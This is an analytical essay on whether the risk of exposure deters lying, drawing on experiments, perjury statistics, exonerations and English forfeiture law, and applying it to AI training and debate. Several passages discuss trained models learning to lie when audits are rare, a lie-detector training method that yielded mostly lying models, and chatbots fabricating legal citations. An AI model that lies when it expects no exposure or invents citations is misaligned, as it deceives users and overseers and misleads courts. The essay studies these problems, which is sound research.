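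*Fact-checking as a deterrent* (Ma, 2023) describes a later, similar intervention with legislators around the time of Donald Trump's first impeachment trial, this time measuring the accuracy of their Twitter posts. The results were less encouraging, with only limited evidence of an effect, even where local news outlets had recently partnered with fact-checkers.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, tested actual exposure instead of a warning. They worked with the Italian fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica and followed 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly selected one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and then one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of that statement and tagged the politician on Twitter.

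The ten politicians whom Pagella Politica fact-checked made fewer incorrect statements for up to eight weeks afterward. But they did not make more correct ones, and partly replaced the incorrect statements with silence or with claims that nobody could check. An opponent cannot prove that such a claim is a lie, and the same was true of Samuel Bronston's answer about his company's account.

Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that each further fact-check hurts a politician more than the last. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) offers some evidence that fact-checks hurt politicians at all. In three studies about abortion, fact-checks lowered people's opinions of political figures who had spread misinformation.

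### Witnesses and trained models

The laboratory experiments involved little money. In Laske and Saccardo's one-shot game, only one participant in 20 received the bonus payment, so the extra $10 from a successful lie was worth 50 cents on average. Even the heaviest fine took away only money the experimenters had offered. With so little at stake, a mild dislike of lying can be enough to keep people honest, and nearly half the senders told the truth when there were no audits. A driver who faces bankruptcy or prison has a much stronger reason to lie, and the experiments can't show how many of those honest senders would stay honest in that position.

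Exposure was also much simpler than in court, because senders knew the odds and an audit always revealed a lie. The fines were automatic too, whereas somebody has to decide to punish a perjurer. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) analyses this decision with a model and a laboratory experiment. When guilt is uncertain, higher fines may make people less willing to punish and so weaken deterrence. The strong response to fines in the die-roll game may therefore overstate what heavier perjury sentences would achieve.

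Most witnesses testify rarely, so they most resemble the senders who made a single decision. If those results carry over, telling witnesses that courts expose half of all lies instead of a twentieth would make little difference. But a witness may have a lawyer who has seen many trials and can say whether the risk of exposure is unusually high. Police officers and professional expert witnesses testify repeatedly and can learn what they get away with, so the 20-round game is a better comparison for them.

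The 20-round game also resembles model training more than a single court appearance does. A model in training makes many attempts and receives a reward or penalty after each, so how often its lies are exposed can affect its behaviour even if nobody tells it the odds. This is some reason to expect a trained model to respond to both the chance of exposure and the penalty, as the senders did after the first round.

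Trained models could lie at very different rates from people, however. At a 5% chance of an audit, lying earned much more than honesty under either fine, yet people lied in only 30% of the later rounds under the lighter fine and 16% under the heavier one. Training a model on the same payoffs would push it towards lying almost every time, unless it kept some existing tendency to be honest. One of the training methods Cundy and Gleave tested with lie detectors did produce models that mostly lied.

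## How often lies in court are discovered and prosecuted

In the die-roll game, the experimenters knew what each sender had rolled, so they could count every lie. Researchers can't do this with court files. Suppose the driver swears that the light was green, the cyclist swears that it was red, and the judge finds for the cyclist. The file contains both statements and the verdict, but not what the driver remembered. He may have lied, he may have misread the light in the low sun, or he may have been right and the judge wrong. If a judge believes a lie, the file records it as a finding of fact.

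Rereading the transcript would probably not expose many lies, since even police officers and detectives do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from the truth.

We can't infer how many witnesses lie from the number convicted of perjury. Suppose courts convict one witness of perjury for every 1,000 who testify. That rate is consistent with ten witnesses lying and nine escaping conviction, or with 300 lying and 299 escaping.

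### Perjury prosecutions

Perjury cases have long been a tiny part of American federal courts' work. The first two rows of this table come from Cooter and Emons, and the last comes from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline*.

| Period | What the figure counts | Perjury | All crimes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 and 1957 | Criminal cases | 161 | 56,859 | 1 in 353 |
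| 1997 | Criminal cases | 87 | Nearly 50,000 | About 1 in 570 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | People sentenced | 13 | 62,097 | 1 in 4,777 |

The percentage fell by almost two-fifths over the first 40 years, although Cooter and Emons say it changed little. The number of perjury cases stayed at 80 to 90 a year. In 1970, during that period, Congress passed the statute on false declarations in court. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), it was meant to make perjury easier to prosecute by avoiding some technicalities of the older law. There is no sign of that effect in the 1997 total.

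The fall since 1997 is harder to judge because the 2025 figure counts sentences instead of charges. It covers people whose sentence depended mainly on the federal sentencing guideline for perjury. For some lies about criminal offences, judges instead use the guideline for accessories to a crime. That guideline was the main one in 73 cases, many of which probably involved no perjury. Even if all of them did, the total would be 86, or about one case in 720.

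TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that tracks Justice Department records, counted two prosecutions and eight convictions under the general perjury statute in the first eight months of fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to May 2026). Convictions can outnumber prosecutions because some cases began in earlier years. The count excludes cases under the false-declarations statute, which prosecutors can use for lies told in court. For comparison, the government reported 85,645 new prosecutions of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to TRAC's *Prosecutions for 2025*.

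Dividing by all criminal cases also makes perjury look rarer than it is among people who testify. About 96% of the people in the Sentencing Commission's 2025 data received a shorter sentence for accepting responsibility, which usually means they pleaded guilty, so most of them never testified at a trial. It would be better to divide by the number of people who testified under oath, including in civil cases, but these figures do not include that number. Perjury in civil suits leads to especially few prosecutions. Cooter and Emons cite a search of computer records that found 25 federal cases in 1998.

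English prosecutors brought more perjury cases than American federal prosecutors did, though these numbers are old. Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, lists 149 prosecutions and 135 convictions in England and Wales for 1979, 203 convictions for 1988, and 193 for 1995. Hansard (1999) lists 238 prosecutions and 173 convictions for 1997. The Hansard (1997) figures include several kinds of false statement made outside court, so they overstate how many witnesses were tried for lying. The longest prison sentence between 1979 and 1997 was five years, and the maximum was seven.

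*Perjury and false statements*, an article on people convicted between 1979 and 2001, describes a decline in both recorded offences and convictions. It also found that only about one in forty of those convicted was convicted of perjury again. This low rate may not be due to the punishment, since most people rarely testify, and someone who lied a second time might not have been caught.

More recent counts from elsewhere are also low:

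- In the family courts of England and Wales, prosecutors charged 16 people in 2016, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Family Courts* (2017), which relied on a manual search of files.
- In Scotland, no more than three people a year faced prosecution with perjury as the main charge between 2015–16 and 2019–20, according to the Scottish Government's *Statistics for perjury charges* (2022).
- In the Australian state of Victoria, the higher courts sentenced 42 charges of perjury in the five years to June 2024, half of them with imprisonment, according to the sentencing database SACStat.

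All these figures count charges or sentences, so they omit cases that police investigated and dropped. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2023) reported that police there investigated 389 cases of false evidence and other offences against public justice from 2018 to 2022, and that 61 of them (16%) reached court. Some of the others were still open, and the rest ended in a warning or no action. The category is wider than perjury, but the figures suggest that many suspected offences never lead to a charge.

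### Why prosecutors bring so few cases

Proving that a statement was false is the easier part of a perjury case. The prosecutor must also prove that the witness knew it was false and that it mattered to the case. American courts also interpret testimony narrowly, as they did in Samuel Bronston's case, so the questioning lawyer must have gotten the witness to say something specific and false. If a driver testified only that he "thought" the light was green, the prosecutor would have to prove that he didn't think so.

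Prosecutors also have limited time, and a perjury case often requires a second trial about testimony given in the first. The cyclist would have to testify again, and the prosecution would have to meet the criminal standard of proof, in a dispute that the civil court has already settled in her favour. If a jury has just convicted the liar of a serious crime, a perjury conviction may add little to the sentence.

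A judge can punish a defendant's lie by increasing the sentence, as happened to Sharon Dunnigan, which takes much less effort than a perjury prosecution. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 1,355 people received this kind of increase for obstructing justice in fiscal 2025, about a hundred times as many as the 13 sentenced mainly under the perjury guideline. The increase also covers conduct such as threatening witnesses and destroying evidence, and the Commission's table does not separate out lies under oath. Still, counting only perjury prosecutions misses some of the punishment for lying.

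Many lies are also of kinds that lawyers expect and let pass. The law professor Franklin Zimring, quoted by Cooter and Emons, observed that nobody expects a new charge when a defendant denies the crime on the stand and the jury convicts anyway. Judges and juries similarly discount a witness's convenient loss of memory. In 1973, a committee of British jurists thought perjury was prosecuted very rarely compared with how often witnesses clearly committed it.

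The perjury cases that do reach court tend to be unusual. American prosecutors could not convict the former diplomat Alger Hiss of spying, but convicted him of perjury. Other prosecutors have charged an orthopaedic surgeon who repeatedly inflated his credentials as an expert witness, and a clergyman who lied in a lawsuit against a newspaper that had reported his affair. A witness's credentials are easy to check, but a sample of perjury convictions will contain few lies about things that are hard to check, such as what colour a driver saw for two seconds.

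When a prosecutor declines to charge a witness with lying, the person harmed by the lie usually can't sue instead. In the United States and Britain, witnesses are generally immune from civil suits over what they say in court, even if the lie was outrageous and costly. The British jurists wanted to let victims claim damages. South Australia allows such claims over perjury in civil cases, and German law allows them in narrow circumstances, but Cooter and Emons found that these claims were rare everywhere.

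### Lies found after a wrongful conviction

Some lies come to light years later, when a court clears the person they helped convict. The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, had recorded 3,646 exonerations between 1989 and the end of 2024. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists perjury or another false accusation in 106 of that year's 147 exonerations, or 72%.

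The Registry's next report, reproduced in The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026), lists 97 exonerations for 2025. That total will grow, since the Registry has added eleven cases to its original count for 2024. A second excerpt, in Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026), shows that police officers or other officials committed perjury in 30 of the 97 cases.

People exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. This average doesn't measure how long it took to discover the lie, because a court may take years to act on a discovery, or may release the prisoner first. For example, a Minneapolis jury convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary in 1998 after a neighbour claimed to have seen him running from the house. Townsend later met the neighbour in prison, where the neighbour admitted being the burglar and naming Townsend to mislead the police. Townsend left prison in 2007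 but did not receive a full pardon until July 2025.

At Gilbert Merritt III's murder trial in Virginia in 2001, an acquaintance falsely testified that Merritt had confessed. She later recanted and said that a detective, Glenn Ford, had coerced her. Ford was himself convicted of crimes in 2010, but Merritt was not exonerated until 2024.

The 72% figure is the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a lie or false accusation. It does not measure how often witnesses lie. Suppose 1,000 people testify for the prosecution and 50 of them, or 5%, lie. If courts eventually overturn four convictions, three of which involved lies, the share among exonerations is 75%. It would still be 75% if 300 witnesses had lied and courts had overturned the same four convictions.

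The Registry's cases are also unrepresentative, because each needs an innocent person, a conviction, and someone able to get it reversed. Organisations that specialise in this work took part in 63% of the 2024 exonerations, and more than half of the convictions were for murder. Few people would spend years reopening a minor case. The Registry also excludes lies that help guilty defendants go free and lies told in civil suits. Even among false convictions, the Wrongful Convictions Blog's *The National Registry of Exonerations Releases Grim, Eye-Opening Report* (2021) quotes the Registry as believing that the vast majority are never corrected.

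These cases show that a lie can survive even when the person best placed to dispute it has every reason to do so. Townsend knew that he had not been in the house but had no way to prove it. Often the evidence existed but the defence did not have it. In 95 of the 147 exonerations in 2024, officials had failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defendant. Without such evidence, even a skilled defence lawyer can have nothing to show the jury. Other innocent defendants plead guilty, so nobody cross-examines the witnesses against them.

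### Police testimony

In 1994 the Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police, reported that false testimony was so common in some precincts that officers had a word for it, "testilying". Officers lied to hide police crimes, but also for convenience. According to Cooter and Emons, if a trial fell on an officer's day off, a colleague on duty would testify to having seen what only the absent officer had seen.

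Lawyers and judges seem to have known about such lies. Myron Orfield interviewed judges, prosecutors and public defenders in Chicago for a study published in 1992. Most of them, including most of the prosecutors, believed that officers at least sometimes lied at hearings on whether the police had obtained evidence legally. These were the opinions of a small group in one city, and people can easily misjudge how often others lie, but prosecutors had little reason to exaggerate dishonesty on their own side.

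If a police officer admits at a suppression hearing that a search was illegal, the judge may exclude the drugs or gun it turned up, and the case may collapse. An officer who has so little chance of winning honestly loses almost nothing by lying, unless the lie carries a further penalty. A prosecutor would normally bring a perjury charge, but that prosecutor may have called the officer as a witness and may need the same officer again next week.

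A judge who disbelieves a police officer can exclude the evidence, but that does not discipline the officer. In 2018 Joseph Goldstein of *The New York Times* reported more than 25 occasions since the start of 2015 when judges or prosecutors had concluded that a key part of a New York officer's testimony was probably untrue. A follow-up article described officers who were promoted after being accused of lying. These were cases that reporters could find, so they can't show how often officers lie or what usually happens to those who do.

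The Registry's figures on police perjury have a different weakness, because one exposed officer can account for many cases. Of the 147 exonerations in 2024, 17 resulted from misconduct by one Houston narcotics officer, Gerald Goines. In Chicago, courts have cleared more than 200 people of possessing drugs and weapons that Sergeant Ronald Watts and his colleagues had planted. Exposing another such officer next year could sharply increase the number of exonerations even if police were lying no more than before.

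These clusters also show how much an officer can get away with before being exposed. Six of the exonerations Levy describes stem from one 1987 murder in Chicago. The six men are among more than 50 people wrongly convicted through the misconduct of Detective Reynaldo Guevara, his partner and, in some cases, other detectives, who coerced confessions and identifications. Together, the six spent more than 110 years in prison, and one died there.

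### Surveys and a lie detector

Psychologists have also tried to estimate lying directly, rather than relying on lies that were exposed. In the first part of a two-part study, they used reported behaviour to estimate that perjury occurred in 29.9% of interactions with legal personnel. That category is broad, and not every conversation with a lawyer or police officer takes place under oath. People may also forget their lies or hide them from researchers.

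In the second part, the psychologists used a "shredder" test, in which people typically mark their own answers, shred the sheet and then report their score. They classed 54% of participants as having behaved in a way that resembled perjury. Paying people for higher scores did not change how many did so. The test may provide some evidence of people's willingness to lie when a lie seems impossible to check, but it leaves out the cross-examiner, the penalty and the other side's evidence, which are supposed to keep witnesses honest.

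A much higher estimate comes from Chicago paternity suits in the 1950s. John E. Reid and Associates, a lie-detector firm, tested the parties in 312 disputed cases over six years and concluded that 93% had lied in some respect when they testified about their sexual relationship. Cooter and Emons cite this estimate as part of what they call overwhelming evidence that slanted testimony is endemic.

This is weak evidence about witnesses in general. The firm was judging people with the technique it sold, and a polygraph records bodily signs such as pulse and breathing, which can change because an honest person is frightened. The two parties in each case also disagreed, so at least one account was likely to be wrong. The phrase "in some respect" is broad enough that the firm counted both a man who denied ever having had sex with the mother and a woman who exaggerated how many times they had. Many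 of these people may well have lied, but the percentage is a poor guide to how often witnesses with no stake in a case lie, such as a pedestrian who saw two strangers' cars collide.

### Whether rare prosecutions can still deter

A defender of perjury law could accept all of this and reply that witnesses do not read the statistics. A witness's decision whether to lie depends on the risk they believe they face.

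The break-even formula shows how much that belief could matter. Suppose the driver has the same chances of winning as before, 0.1 honestly and 0.9 with an unexposed lie, and would give up 50 wins to avoid a perjury conviction. The penalty *F* is then 50 times the chance that exposure leads to a conviction.

| Believed chance of conviction after exposure | Penalty (*F*) | Exposure chance needed to deter him |
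|---|---|---|
| Certain | 50 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 57% |
| None | 0 | 89% |

A fairly small risk of exposure will keep the driver honest if he believes the chance is one in ten when it is really one in 100. Some people do expect the worse outcome, as many did in Agranov and Buyalskaya's card experiment, but those fines were only a few dollars, so the experiment is weak evidence of what witnesses believe about prison. A witness can also ask a lawyer about the real risk, and a police officer who has testified a hundred times already knows it from experience.

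Exposure can also harm a lying witness without a prosecution. Cooter and Emons note that a poor performance under cross-examination can damage a witness's reputation, especially if the judge criticises the witness. That should worry a surgeon who earns fees as an expert witness more than a driver who will never be in court again. The driver may also lose the jury's trust, but that does him little harm if he had no honest case to begin with.

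Court records cannot show how many witnesses decide against lying, because that decision leaves no record. A court could have no perjury cases because the threat of prosecution kept every witness honest or because nobody enforced the law. Changes over time are also ambiguous. English perjury convictions rose by half between 1979 and 1988, which could mean that more people lied, that prosecutors charged perjury more readily, or simply that more people testified.

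To measure deterrence, researchers would need to change how risky witnesses think lying is without changing anything else. A court might tell a random half of its witnesses about recent perjury convictions, much as Nyhan and Reifler warned a random third of the legislators in their study about fact-checkers. To know who had lied, the researchers would also need cases with an independent record of the facts, such as footage from a camera that the witnesses did not know about.

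## What courts do when a party is caught lying

If the cyclist's lawyer proves during the trial that the driver lied, the judge or jury will usually trust the driver less and decide the case on the rest of the evidence, and he may still win.

A dishonest defendant won a recent English case about a classic-car fraud. Solicitors Journal's *Carl v Limbani* reports that Mr Limbani greatly understated his involvement in his defence and witness statement. In England the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, but the court refused to award Limbani his costs, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in July 2026. According to 4 Pump Court's *Classic car fraud, conduct and costs*, a judge can impose such a penalty even if the dishonesty didn't add to the cost of the case, as long as the penalty is proportionate.

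### One lie and the rest of the testimony

The old Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") recommends a much harsher response. In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that courts were bound to apply it to a witness who deliberately lied about a material fact.

Modern American jury instructions let jurors decide whether to apply the maxim. The Ninth Circuit's model instructions for civil trials, for example, tell jurors that if a witness deliberately lied about something important, they may disbelieve everything the witness said, or accept the parts they think are true and ignore the rest. The evidence scholar Wigmore thought the maxim was worthless, partly because jurors are free to disbelieve a witness without it.

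English judges warn jurors against reading too much into a defendant's lie, following *R v Lucas* (1981). In that case, the Court of Appeal held that a lie can support the prosecution's case only if it was deliberate, concerned a material issue, was told out of guilt and fear of the truth, and is shown to be a lie by other evidence. The court added that people also lie to strengthen a just cause, out of shame, or to hide disgraceful behaviour from their families. For example, a driver accused of running a red light might lie about where he was going because he was on his way to see a lover, which has no bearing on whether he ran the light.

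Lord Toulson, a judge in the UK Supreme Court case *Versloot Dredging BV and another v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016), thought that lies told by innocent defendants to improve a good case are probably the most common cause of wrongful convictions, but he gave no figures. The American exoneration records count lies by witnesses and accusers, not defendants, so they can't confirm or refute this.

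### A claim for £838,616 that was worth £88,717

In 2003 a worker named Summers fell from a stacker truck and broke bones in his right hand and left heel. His employer, Fairclough Homes, was liable. In December 2008 he claimed £838,616, saying he was in constant pain, needed crutches outdoors and had not worked since the accident.

The employer's insurers had been secretly filming Summers since October 2007. The footage showed him loading a van without difficulty. Twice he left home without crutches, used them to enter and leave a medical expert's premises, and came home without them. The trial judge found beyond reasonable doubt that he had lied. But the judge also found that the accident had kept him off work for about four years, and assessed his damages at £88,716.76.

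The insurers wanted the courts to throw out the whole claim. In *Fairclough Homes Limited v Summers* (2012), the UK Supreme Court decided that courts had the power to do this after a trial, but should use it only in "very exceptional circumstances". It gave the example of a massive attempt to deceive the court over a claim worth very little. A London county court threw out a claim of that kind a few months later, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *The strike out jurisdiction lives on* (2013).

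The insurers had argued that nothing less would deter dishonest claimants. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a judge can disbelieve a liar's other evidence, make the liar pay costs, reduce the interest on the damages, and allow proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. It also thought Summers would probably have received somewhat more if he had been honest, since the trial judge had refused to believe him without supporting evidence.

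Summers escaped most of these penalties. The trial judge awarded him full interest, made the employer pay most of his costs up to February 2008, and refused to allow contempt proceedings. Prosecutors decided that charging him was not in the public interest. The Supreme Court attributed this largely to the insurers, who had refused to negotiate because they wanted a test case. It also noted that Summers would probably receive little of the award after deductions for an advance payment and more than £63,000 in state benefits, though these deductions were not a penalty for lying.

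### Losing the false 20 or all 120

Suppose a claimant has a valid claim of 100 and adds a false 20. If a court that catches the lie rejects only the false 20, the claimant gets 120 if the lie works and 100 if it doesn't. The claimant therefore gains on average by lying, unless exposure is certain.

Under a forfeiture rule, an exposed liar gets nothing. Lying therefore yields 120 × (1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance of exposure. This is more than 100 only if *p* is below one in six. The table shows the minimum chance of exposure that removes the gain from lying for this claimant and two others, ignoring legal costs.

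| Valid claim | False addition | Minimum *p* if only the addition is lost | Minimum *p* if everything is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100% | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 110 | 100% | 92% |

Forfeiture works best on people whose claims are mostly honest, because they have the most to lose. It does little to deter someone who greatly exaggerates a minor injury. If Summers would have won the full £838,616 by lying undetected, the threat of losing everything would have deterred him only if he thought the chance of exposure was at least 89%.

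A fixed penalty can also deter lying. If the first claimant loses the false 20 and pays 30 in costs, the chance of exposure must be at least 40% to deter the lie. With costs of 100, the minimum is 17%, the same as under forfeiture. A judge can adjust a costs penalty to the seriousness of the lie, whereas the size of a forfeiture depends on how much of the claim was true.

Forfeiture also increases what a claimant loses when a judge mistakes an honest error for a lie. If the claimant added the 20 in good faith, the ordinary rule takes away only that 20, which was never due, while forfeiture also takes away the valid 100.

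### Section 57 and fundamental dishonesty

Section 57 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* covers personal injury cases in England and Wales where the court has found that the claimant is entitled to damages. If the defendant shows that the claimant was probably "fundamentally dishonest", the court must dismiss the whole claim, including the honest parts, unless this would cause the claimant "substantial injustice". Deka Chambers' *New law* (2015) observed that Summers might have lost his entire £88,716 under this rule.

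Section 57 also covers dishonesty about another person's claim from the same incident. In 2009 the Court of Appeal let a couple keep their damages for a car crash even though they had supported a false claim that the man's mother was in the car. Under section 57, they could have lost all of those damages.

The Act does not define fundamental dishonesty. The leading test comes from a 2018 High Court case in which a Mr Sinfield claimed against the organisers of the London Olympics. The claimant's dishonesty must have "substantially affected the presentation of his case" in a way that could have significantly harmed the defendant (quoted in Temple Garden Chambers, 2018).

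Sinfield said he had hired a gardener because of his injury, but he had employed one for years. He also produced invoices he had written himself. The trial judge thought this did not contaminate the rest of the claim and awarded him almost £27,000, the Law Gazette reported. The High Court reversed the decision, so Sinfield lost the money and had to pay the organisers' costs.

An honest mistake should not trigger section 57. In June 2026 the High Court rejected the insurer AXA's appeal against an award of £3,609.83 to a driver, David Maher, as Solicitors Journal's *AXA Insurance v Maher* reports. AXA disputed his account of when his pain began. The trial judge had found that even if Maher was wrong about the early pain, he genuinely believed he had felt it, according to Insurance Business' *Court rejects AXA's bid to call injured driver fundamentally dishonest*.

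The exception for substantial injustice is narrow. The judge in *London Organising Committee of The Olympic and Paralympic Games (Locog) v Sinfield* reasoned that losing the honest part of a claim cannot be enough to qualify, because Parliament intended that loss to punish and deter. He did not say what would be enough. In a 2022 case, quoted in Clyde & Co's *The beginnings of a test for substantial injustice?* (2024), the same judge wrote that county court judges "will generally know it when they see it". Claimants and their lawyers therefore cannot be sure what will qualify, even when the claim is large. In the 2024 case that Clyde & Co discuss, the court assessed a dishonest claimant's damages at £596,704 before deciding whether she could keep them.

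Forfeiture can also benefit someone who has done serious wrong. Wilson's *Fundamental Dishonesty* describes a claimant, Taiwo, who proved that she had suffered harassment and assault. The judge dismissed her claim because she had lied about her marriage and state benefits and exaggerated her disability. In 2025 the High Court refused her permission to appeal.

Section 57 is milder than it looks when legal costs are high, because the court must record the damages it would have awarded and subtract them from the costs it orders the claimant to pay. Suppose the valid claim is worth 100 and the costs order is 150. Without section 57, the claimant receives 100 and pays 150, a net loss of 50. With it, the claimant receives nothing and pays 50, so the loss is the same. If the costs order is only 60, though, the claimant ends up with 40 without section 57 and nothing with it.

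### Whether section 57 changed behaviour

Much of the public comment on section 57's effects comes from law firms that defend claims for insurers. One such firm, DWF, refers to the reform's success in *Ten Years of Section 57* (2025), while noting calls to repeal the section or restrict allegations of dishonesty. Exchange Chambers' *Fundamental dishonesty* (2026) calls for another look at the law, including the notice claimants should get of such an allegation.

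The number of dishonesty findings does not show whether the threat deters lying. According to a headline in Claims Media's *Section 57*, findings had reached 500 by May 2019, but each was a case in which the threat failed to keep a claimant honest. As with perjury convictions, a rise in findings need not mean that more people lied. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Resurgence of fundamental dishonesty findings* reports that the fraud team at DAC Beachcroft, another firm that acts for insurers, welcomed a rise in findings and complained that judges had been very inconsistent.

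In *Versloot*, Lord Hughes cited an Association of British Insurers estimate that inflated and invented claims came to between £1.32 billion and £2.1 billion a year. A government task force accepted the estimate in January 2016. Insurers benefit from tougher rules, so they have an interest in a high figure. The estimate also came too early to show much about a law that applied only to claims started from April 2015.

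A fall in injury claims would be hard to interpret, because other things changed too. Since 2013, most injured claimants who lose have not had to pay the defendant's costs unless the court finds them fundamentally dishonest, so lying was already riskier before section 57. In 2013 the government also banned the referral fees that firms received for passing claims to lawyers, and in 2021 it cut compensation for whiplash. Between those changes, the pandemic kept many drivers off the roads.

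None of this evidence isolates a deterrent effect. A comparison with Scotland, where section 57 does not apply, might help, but only if researchers could tell exaggerated claims from honest ones in both places.

### An unnecessary lie about a ship's alarm

Insurance law has used forfeiture for much longer. Since at least 1866, English courts have held that a policyholder who dishonestly exaggerates a claim recovers nothing, even for the part of the loss that was real. Judges usually justify this rule by saying that without it, a policyholder would gain if the lie succeeded and lose nothing if it failed.

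The question in *Versloot* was whether the rule also covered a lie told to support an entirely valid claim. In January 2010 seawater flooded the engine room of a cargo ship, the *DC Merwestone*, and ruined its main engine. The insurers asked the owners to explain. Chris Kornet, who worked for the ship's managers, had a theory that the bilge alarm had sounded at about noon the day before and the crew had ignored it because the ship was rolling in heavy weather. He falsely told the insurers' solicitors that the crew had told him this. He was frustrated at the delay in payment and wanted to draw attention away from the state of the ship.

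The trial judge found that the policy covered the flooding whether or not the alarm had sounded. He still held that the lie forfeited the claim, worth about €3.2 million, and said he regretted the result. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision by four votes to one.

Lord Sumption, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that people who exaggerate a claim should lose all of it, because they are trying to get money they aren't owed. Kornet's lie could only have helped the owners get what the insurers already owed them. The insurers might have wasted time investigating the lie, but Sumption thought losing the entire claim was far too heavy a penalty for that.

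Lord Hughes added that insurers and judges will doubt the rest of such a liar's claim, a court may order the liar to pay costs, and other insurers may refuse cover or charge more. He also pointed out that the forfeiture rule stops applying once a lawsuit begins. If Kornet had told the same lie in the witness box instead of in an email, the owners would have kept their claim.

Lord Mance dissented, defending a view he had first put forward in 2002. He argued that people tell such lies because they fear their claim is weak, and that a court learns only afterwards that the claim was valid. Many of these lies are never discovered, because the insurer pays. If exposure carries no penalty, a claimant whose first lie fails can try another. Mance called the majority's approach "a charter for untruth". He also thought it inconsistent, because the same reasoning would let someone who exaggerated a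 claim keep the valid part.

Mance's argument is stronger on deterrence. Suppose a shipowner thinks the truth has a 50% chance of winning a claim worth 100, and that a lie would raise this to 80% if nobody exposed it. Under the majority's rule, an exposed liar still has the 50% chance, so lying increases the expected recovery unless exposure is certain. Under Mance's rule, an exposed liar loses the claim, so lying stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 37.5%. The penalties Hughes listed narrow the gap between the two rules, but Mance doubted that a possible costs order would outweigh the attraction of the lie.

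The majority's case is stronger on proportionality, but neither side had much evidence about how people behave. The owners argued that little empirical evidence showed forfeiture deters fraud. Sumption saw some force in this but thought it irrelevant, because courts can rarely measure such effects and have to rely on "judicial instincts about the motivation of rational beings". Toulson doubted that the ruling would encourage anyone with a valid claim to lie. Hughes described insurance fraud as endemic, although the forfeiture rule was by then 150 years old. The rule has not eliminated insurance fraud, but there might have been more without it.

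### Fraud on the court in the United States

American judges can dismiss a case for "fraud on the court". A leading example is *Aoude v. Mobil Oil Corp.* (1989), in which a petrol station operator sued Mobil and attached a fabricated purchase agreement to his complaint. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal.

The First Circuit required clear and convincing proof of a deliberate scheme to interfere with the court's ability to decide the case impartially. It did not matter that Mobil had discovered the fabrication in time. If courts excused every failed scheme, a party could gain by lying and lose nothing if caught, which was the same concern the English insurance judges had.

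Courts generally leave a witness's ordinary lie to cross-examination and the jury. A driver who says the light was green when he remembers it as red would therefore probably not have his defence thrown out, but he might if he forged the signal controller's log.

### Automatic loss in a debate

Forfeiture has an extra drawback in AI debate, because it can make the wrong answer win. When a court dismisses a claim under section 57, its order still records what the injury was worth, and the dismissal is not a finding that the claimant was never hurt. In a debate, people take the winner's answer as the result. If Alice correctly says that the light was red but invents a second witness, an automatic loss makes the result "green".

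Suppose a judge finds that exactly one debater lied in each of 300 debates, and that in 270 of them the liar was defending the false answer. If the liar automatically loses, the judge reaches the wrong answer in the other 30, or 10% of the 300. The judge should weigh all the evidence instead if that would get more than 90% of these debates right, and use the automatic rule if it would get less than 90% right.

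Deterrence changes this calculation. Suppose automatic loss reduces the 270 lies to 30, but the 30 on the true side were honest mistakes that the judge took for lies, which no penalty can deter. Automatic loss would then give the wrong answer half of the time it was used, so catching a debater in an apparent lie would no longer help the judge tell which answer was true. The rule that one exposed flaw is enough carries a similar risk.

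One solution is for the judge to report "red" as the answer but still count the debate as a loss for Alice in training, much as section 57 makes courts record the damages they refuse to award. But Bob would earn a reward for defending "green", so training would partly reinforce false answers. The judge could instead penalise Alice without rewarding Bob, but Bob would then have less reason to look for her lies.

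A debate judge would find it difficult to follow the *Versloot* majority in excusing lies that made no difference. The trial judge knew that the alarm was irrelevant only because he had worked out in detail how the water got in. A debate judge who could establish the facts that thoroughly would have little need for the debaters. Mance's test is easier to apply, because the judge has to decide only whether the lie, if believed, would have significantly improved the liar's chances when it was told.

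## Fabricated legal citations, which are easy to check and still appear

Anyone with a legal database can show in a few minutes that a court decision does not exist, whereas it took a trial to establish how seawater got into the *DC Merwestone*. If the prospect of exposure deters any falsehood, it should deter fabricated citations. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep citing nonexistent decisions, mostly because an AI chatbot made them up.

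Legal arguments usually rely on earlier decisions, and each citation tells readers where to find one, for example by volume and page in a series of law reports. A chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible case name, a correctly formatted citation and a summary that suits the argument, even if no court decided such a case. The fake citation reaches a judge if the person filing the document doesn't look it up.

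Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models. Each model had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about a quarter of their citations. The best models, which date from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, fabricated 6.57%. If each citation carries the same independent risk, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake.

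An opponent or a judge's clerk can detect a fabricated citation by searching for it, because the search turns up either nothing or a different case. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson on the same project, reports that an AI agent caught every non-existent case in their test. Misquotes and misdescriptions of real cases are harder to catch, because somebody has to read the decision.

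Failing to find a case in a free American database doesn't prove that the case is fake, because those databases are incomplete. One weaker model wrongly flagged as fake about two-thirds of the genuine citations that were missing from the free database it searched. But an opponent who looks up a fake citation in a complete database can nearly always prove to the judge that it is fake, so the chance of exposure then depends mainly on whether anybody checks.

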